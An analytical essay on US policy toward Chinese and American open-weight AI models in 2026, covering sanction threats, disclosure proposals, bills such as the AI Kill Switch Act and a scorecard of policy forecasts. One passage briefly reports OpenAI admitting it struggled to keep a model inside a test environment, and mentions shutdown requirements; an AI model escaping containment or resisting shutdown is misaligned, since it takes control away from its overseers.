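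### The argument over Chinese models

After Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, the administration turned its attention to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen American technology through distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reported that Entity List designations were also "on the table". A company on that list may need a US licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Listing would make it harder for the company to train its next model, but would not remove existing copies of its weights from American computers.

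ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says officials had also considered draft rules against Chinese open models and an order making American hosting companies liable if a Chinese model turned out to be insecure. Both failed because other officials worried about the effect on innovation. Several of the officials who had objected were gone by July, but the administration now preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models through purchasing rules, threats of listing and security warnings, an approach one person involved called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

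Technology companies then campaigned for open models. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others argued in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) that American leadership depended on a strong open ecosystem and not on any single frontier model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether they meant it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, noted that many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software and would gain if models became cheap. He added that Nvidia and Microsoft were not offering to open their own main products. These are good reasons to doubt the companies' motives, but they don't refute the case for competition.

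No ban followed. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had put none of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. Meanwhile, Anthropic had introduced defences that it said cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who has long supported open models, suggested that such defences made government action less necessary.

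In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes this as a way to discourage such use without restricting it. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

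Two days later, on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. According to The Record, they warned that removing Chinese models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They objected to the models' origin, and wanted the government to build up American open models as part of the remedy.

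| Position in December 2026 | American open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Federal attitude | Encouraged since July 2025 | Tolerated but discouraged |
| Review before release | Reportedly exempt from the voluntary framework | Outside a framework aimed at American developers |
| Government purchases | Allowed | Bills would prohibit them across the government |
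| Disclosure by companies that use them | No plan | Under discussion |

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues for tolerating Chinese models. It compares banning them to America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. The comparison works for prices but is less useful on security, since a company can test a car before buying it but may not be able to find a weakness deliberately hidden in a model's weights. Brookings considers the alleged security threats poorly supported.

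### The dispute over the exemption

Critics of the exemption object that it covers the models a government can least control after release. Mowshowitz expected open models to reach Mythos's level within about a year. He argues that no government will let every private individual have the powers of a hostile state, so if such a model becomes public, officials will have to monitor the people who might use it. He thinks everyone would be freer if it were not published.

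Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He did not ask for a ban on open weights. He argued that banning Chinese models in America would not address the risks that worried him most, because people elsewhere could still use them.

Defenders of open models reply that closed models are not reliably under control either. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert recalled that outsiders had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it to a small group. Truth on the Market noted that OpenAI had admitted struggling to keep its model inside a test environment. Lambert also argued that a restriction in one country would mainly affect people who obey it. An attacker could still download the model from China, while American defenders would lose a tool. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting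 the government to eliminate their competition.

The critics are right that a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, but the exemption does little practical harm for now. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American framework would not cover them. Reviewing Muse Spark Open or Amazon's Ergo would have delayed models weaker than ones already available for download.

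According to Lambert, a representative of Reflection, a start-up that publishes its models, proposed at a government meeting in June that open models be exempted according to their capabilities. That would be a better basis for an exemption, because it would exempt today's American open models but bring one with Mythos's hacking ability under review. The exemption reported in August has no capability limit.

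### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. It applies only to models that a company hosts. Mowshowitz supported the bill but noted that it exempts open models because they "cannot have a kill switch", so the models that are harder to stop face lighter rules. Supporters of open models could fairly worry that Congress might later remove the exemption, since no developer of open weights could then comply.

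Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would apply its full licensing scheme only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending. This would spare most developers of open models, though perhaps not Meta or Amazon. Opponents complained that a regulator could lower the thresholds. Mowshowitz thought this objection would apply to any law that could prevent catastrophic harm, because such a law can't also guarantee that anyone may publish any model. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reported in December that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

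Two other proposals would restrict the federal government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act would stop it from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The ban would also cover "derivative models", including any substantially derived from a banned model by fine-tuning or distillation.

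That definition could affect many American developers, since researchers everywhere now experiment with Qwen. A start-up that fine-tuned Qwen would have to give up either that model or its defence customers. The definition would also be hard to enforce, because distillation may leave no obvious evidence. Zhou expected even narrow purchasing bans to make contractors avoid Chinese models in their other work.

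None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### Scoring the forecasts

Lambert made the clearest forecasts of American action against open models. On 14 June, two days after the order against Anthropic, he called a similarly aggressive action against an open model "very likely", but did not know whether it would come in three months or two years. No such action came within three months, but the forecast runs until June 2028.

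On 12 July he was more specific, saying the government's most likely next step was to ban, or delay indefinitely, any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected such a model within six months and warned of a possible ban in the same period. He was right about the model. Kimi K3 came out within weeks and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, but the government banned neither. A ban before the six months end on 12 January 2027 looks unlikely, since officials were still discussing disclosure in November.

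Lambert was also trying to prevent what he predicted. He urged supporters of open models to build a coalition and American companies to publish stronger models, and both happened within about three months. His warning may have helped, but it was probably not decisive. On 20 July, about a week before the companies' letter, Axios reported that officials preferred discouragement to a ban. The administration had spent a year describing open models as an American advantage, which made a general ban awkward. A ban limited to Chinese models would have hurt American companies that used them.

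| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ArentFox Schiff, January 2025: no early reversal on AI export controls | The new administration dropped the rule within four months | Failed |
| *AI 2027* co-author: open models face restrictions if AI masters cyberwarfare | AI is much better at hacking, but US open models remain unrestricted | Has not happened; no date |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: the government takes charge of the most advanced research by 2027 or 2028 | Private companies still run it | Not yet due |
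| Lambert, June 2026: aggressive action against an open model within three months to two years | None so far | Not yet due |
| Lambert, July 2026: the next step is probably a ban or indefinite delay | Stronger models came out and the government banned none | Has not happened; window ends in January |
| Polymarket, July 2026: 17% for a ban on an open model in 2026 | No ban | Brier score 0.03 if this lasts |
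| Kalshi, March 2026: 32% for a law regulating AI before 2027 | No qualifying law | Brier score 0.10 if this lasts |

The two markets close in less than a month. Congress usually finishes its annual defence bill in December, so section 1651 has the best chance of becoming law before then. Under Polymarket's rules, it would not count as a ban, because the public could still use the models. Kalshi traders might dispute whether a limit on Defense Department use restricts "US citizens".
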